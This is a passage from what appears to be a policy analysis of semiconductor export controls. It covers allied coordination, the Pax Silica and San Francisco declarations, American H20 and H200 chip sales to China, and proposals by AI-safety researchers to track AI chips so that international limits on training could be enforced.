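**List and licensing policy.** In *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, his 2023 Senate testimony, Wolf argued that joint controls would be more effective and less counterproductive than unilateral ones. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also want Washington to rally its partners. But a shared list would not settle how to treat an NXT:1980i lithography machine bound for a 28-nanometre factory. A veto like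 CoCom's would settle it by letting Washington block the sale, but it would also let The Hague block American sales of AI chips to China, which Washington seems very unlikely to accept.

Coordinated controls would need shared shipping and servicing records. These could probably settle the dispute between Washington and ASML over whether an EUV machine reached China. They would also help track smaller items, such as lenses taken from old machines, which no single government can follow across several borders.

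Governments could most easily prevent another rush of stockpiling by agreeing on new rules in private and publishing them on the same day, with immediate effect. However, Japan normally invites public comment on draft rules, which gives buyers advance warning. Licensing offices could limit stockpiling during that period by capping sales at the previous year's level until the new rules take effect.

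Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allied economies. ASML keeps roughly a third of its revenue as operating profit, so losing the $9 billion of sales that IO+ considers at risk might cost it about $3 billion in profit, or more if it kept its research spending unchanged. The loss would probably be smaller at the moment, because other customers want more machines than ASML can build and could buy some of those meant for China. Washington could offer compensation through tariff exemptions or long-term purchases instead of cash, but American toolmakers, which received nothing for the sales they lost, would object.

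To deter Chinese retaliation, governments would need to agree on Tan's proposed joint threat of counter-measures before a crisis. Shared stockpiles of magnets and gallium would give them more time to negotiate. The Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least another decade.

### Pax Silica

The closest existing thing to such a group is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. It had 24 signatories by the end of its June 2026 summit, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. They include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and the EU, so nearly all the important toolmaking countries belong. Taiwan took part in some sessions but had not signed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*.

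Pax Silica's membership is promising, but its founding text commits no government to restrict anything. Two versions are in circulation. The one in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* supports "coordinating the enforcement" of national policies to protect technology from "countries or entities of concern". The *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website replaces "coordinating" with "cooperation" and omits both the mention of countries of concern and a promise to build only information networks free from their control. It is unclear which governments signed which version, but a government that wants to keep trading with China would find the softer one easier to sign.

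Neither version contains a control list, a licensing policy or a starting date. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

European governments joined Pax Silica for other reasons. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) mentioned resilience, investment and high-tech jobs. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions secure supply chains and opportunities for European business. Neither announcement contains a commitment to tighter export controls, so the Dutch could sign and still lobby against the MATCH Act without contradicting themselves.

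A second document, the San Francisco Declaration, goes somewhat further. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, signed it on 15 November 2026. It defines the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and calls for stronger enforcement of national policies, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that the signatories also promised to coordinate against economic coercion and are planning five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Germany and the Netherlands were not among the first ten signatories but were expected to sign later. This declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations either, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

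The working groups could eventually produce a common list. So far, Pax Silica has made most progress on money and data, though with few results. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a system to verify cargo, beginning in Panama, for up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that any of this money had been spent.

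The fund would not compensate companies for lost exports, and even if it did, all of it would cover less than 3% of the sales ASML might lose in a year. The cargo system could help customs officers spot false declarations, but most known chip smuggling cases involve Malaysia or Singapore, and Malaysia was not among the 24 signatories.

The State Department describes Pax Silica as a "positive-sum partnership" that is not about isolating others, Asia Times reports, so it would be unfair to call it a failed version of CoCom. New mines and factories would make Chinese retaliation less effective, so countries would lose less by restricting exports. But Pax Silica leaves the main question, whether each supplier will stop selling, to separate negotiations.

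### The H20 and H200 decisions

Washington has allowed more American chip sales to China while asking allies to give up sales of their own. Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, to stay below the American performance limits of October 2023. The Trump administration began requiring licences for it in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the United States taking 25% of the revenue. By BIS's measure of computing power, an H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as an H20. BIS adopted case-by-case review for such chips in January 2026.

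The administration gave several reasons for allowing chip sales to China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. He also linked the decision to the deal on rare-earth magnets. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that a ban would give Huawei a protected home market, whose profits it could use to compete abroad. Trump said the H200 sales would support American jobs and taxpayers, and he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

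The Elcano Royal Institute sees a "moving gap" policy behind this, in which Washington lets China buy a generation of chips once a better one is on the way, and the revenue helps Nvidia develop the next. The institute doubts that these sales will keep Chinese companies addicted to American chips, because the companies design their systems to work with several kinds of chip and can switch within months. It describes the H200 decision as a concession to Nvidia's chief executive.

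These reasons are awkward for American diplomats. Sacks's argument for selling chips to China closely resembles ASML's argument for selling it lithography machines. Both say that China has less reason to develop its own product if it can buy the foreign one. American officials also review H200 sales case by case, while the MATCH Act would largely stop the Dutch from reviewing sales of immersion machines the same way.

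The administration can still defend selling chips to China while restricting chipmaking tools as consistent, because chip sales take customers away from Huawei, whereas tool sales help Huawei's suppliers make more chips. But imported H200s immediately add to China's computing power, and limiting that power was the reason Washington gave allies for restricting tools.

In the game, the decisions make an ally doubt that the United States will keep restricting, and they suggest that Washington values security less than it claimed. Writing about the H20, Park similarly argues that uncertain American signals make long-term cooperation harder to sustain. The damage has limits, since Japan and the Netherlands have not withdrawn their controls, but the United States will probably have to offer more to obtain further concessions.

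### Why some researchers want the supply chain to stay concentrated

Some AI researchers care about chokepoints because they think governments may one day want to limit the development of dangerous AI systems everywhere, including in the United States, and could enforce such a limit by tracking AI chips.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a plan of this kind. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and make sure new chips went nowhere else. The plan is feasible today because the supply chain is so concentrated. If many countries could make the best AI chips, tracking the chips would be much harder.

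In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the same institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. They add that export controls can help by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. The agreement would begin with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits and records of every change of owner.

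Records from several supplier countries would make cheating harder. Suppose Korean companies report selling 8 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If each processor uses eight, there should be about 1 million processors. If TSMC reports only 800,000, inspectors have to find out what happened to the other 1.6 million stacks. In today's supply chain, such an agreement would need roughly the following.

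| Country | What it would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | Counts of AI processors that TSMC makes and packages, with their buyers |
| South Korea | Counts and buyers of high-bandwidth memory |
| Netherlands | The location of advanced lithography machines, and a refusal to service them in unmonitored factories |
| Japan | Sales records for advanced tools and materials |
| United States | Nvidia's and AMD's sales records, and inspections of American data centres |
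| China | Inspections of its chip factories and data centres |

The requirements in the last two rows would be the hardest to meet. CoCom could leave out the countries it was aimed at, but an agreement on AI would need China as a member. China would have to trust a monitoring system run largely by countries that had used the same chokepoints against it. If the controls push China to build its own complete supply chain, the concentration that the researchers value will disappear. A short delay followed by Chinese independence would be a poor outcome for them, though a long delay could leave time to negotiate.

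Better software could also undermine the plan by reducing the number of chips a training run needs, since inspectors would have more trouble finding fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow end of that range and about 28 at the fast end.

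### The view from outside the group

China objects to the whole approach. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that AI depends on open-source work, production across many countries and varied markets. It argues that excluding China raises costs, slows innovation and deprives the signatories' own companies of customers, and that a few countries should not set rules for a technology that concerns everyone.

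China has an interest in ending the controls, but other countries share the last complaint. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution against undue restrictions on exporting technology to developing countries for peaceful uses. Many developing countries voted for it, while the United States and most of its allies voted against it. Countries that make no advanced tools have little say over the rules that determine what they can buy. The Elcano Royal Institute calls them "clients" of the American system, which can buy chips on Washington's terms but would be served after US allies in a shortage.

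The group also faces resistance from within. France has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites. In the Philippines, more than 70 organisations oppose a planned Pax Silica industrial zone that they fear will strain water and electricity supplies and displace Indigenous Ayta people.

Belfield's proposal offers outsiders a better bargain, because any country that accepted the safeguards would be allowed to buy the chips. The United States has not offered its partners that much certainty. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later, under a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, because it considered the country a higher-than-normal risk for diversion.
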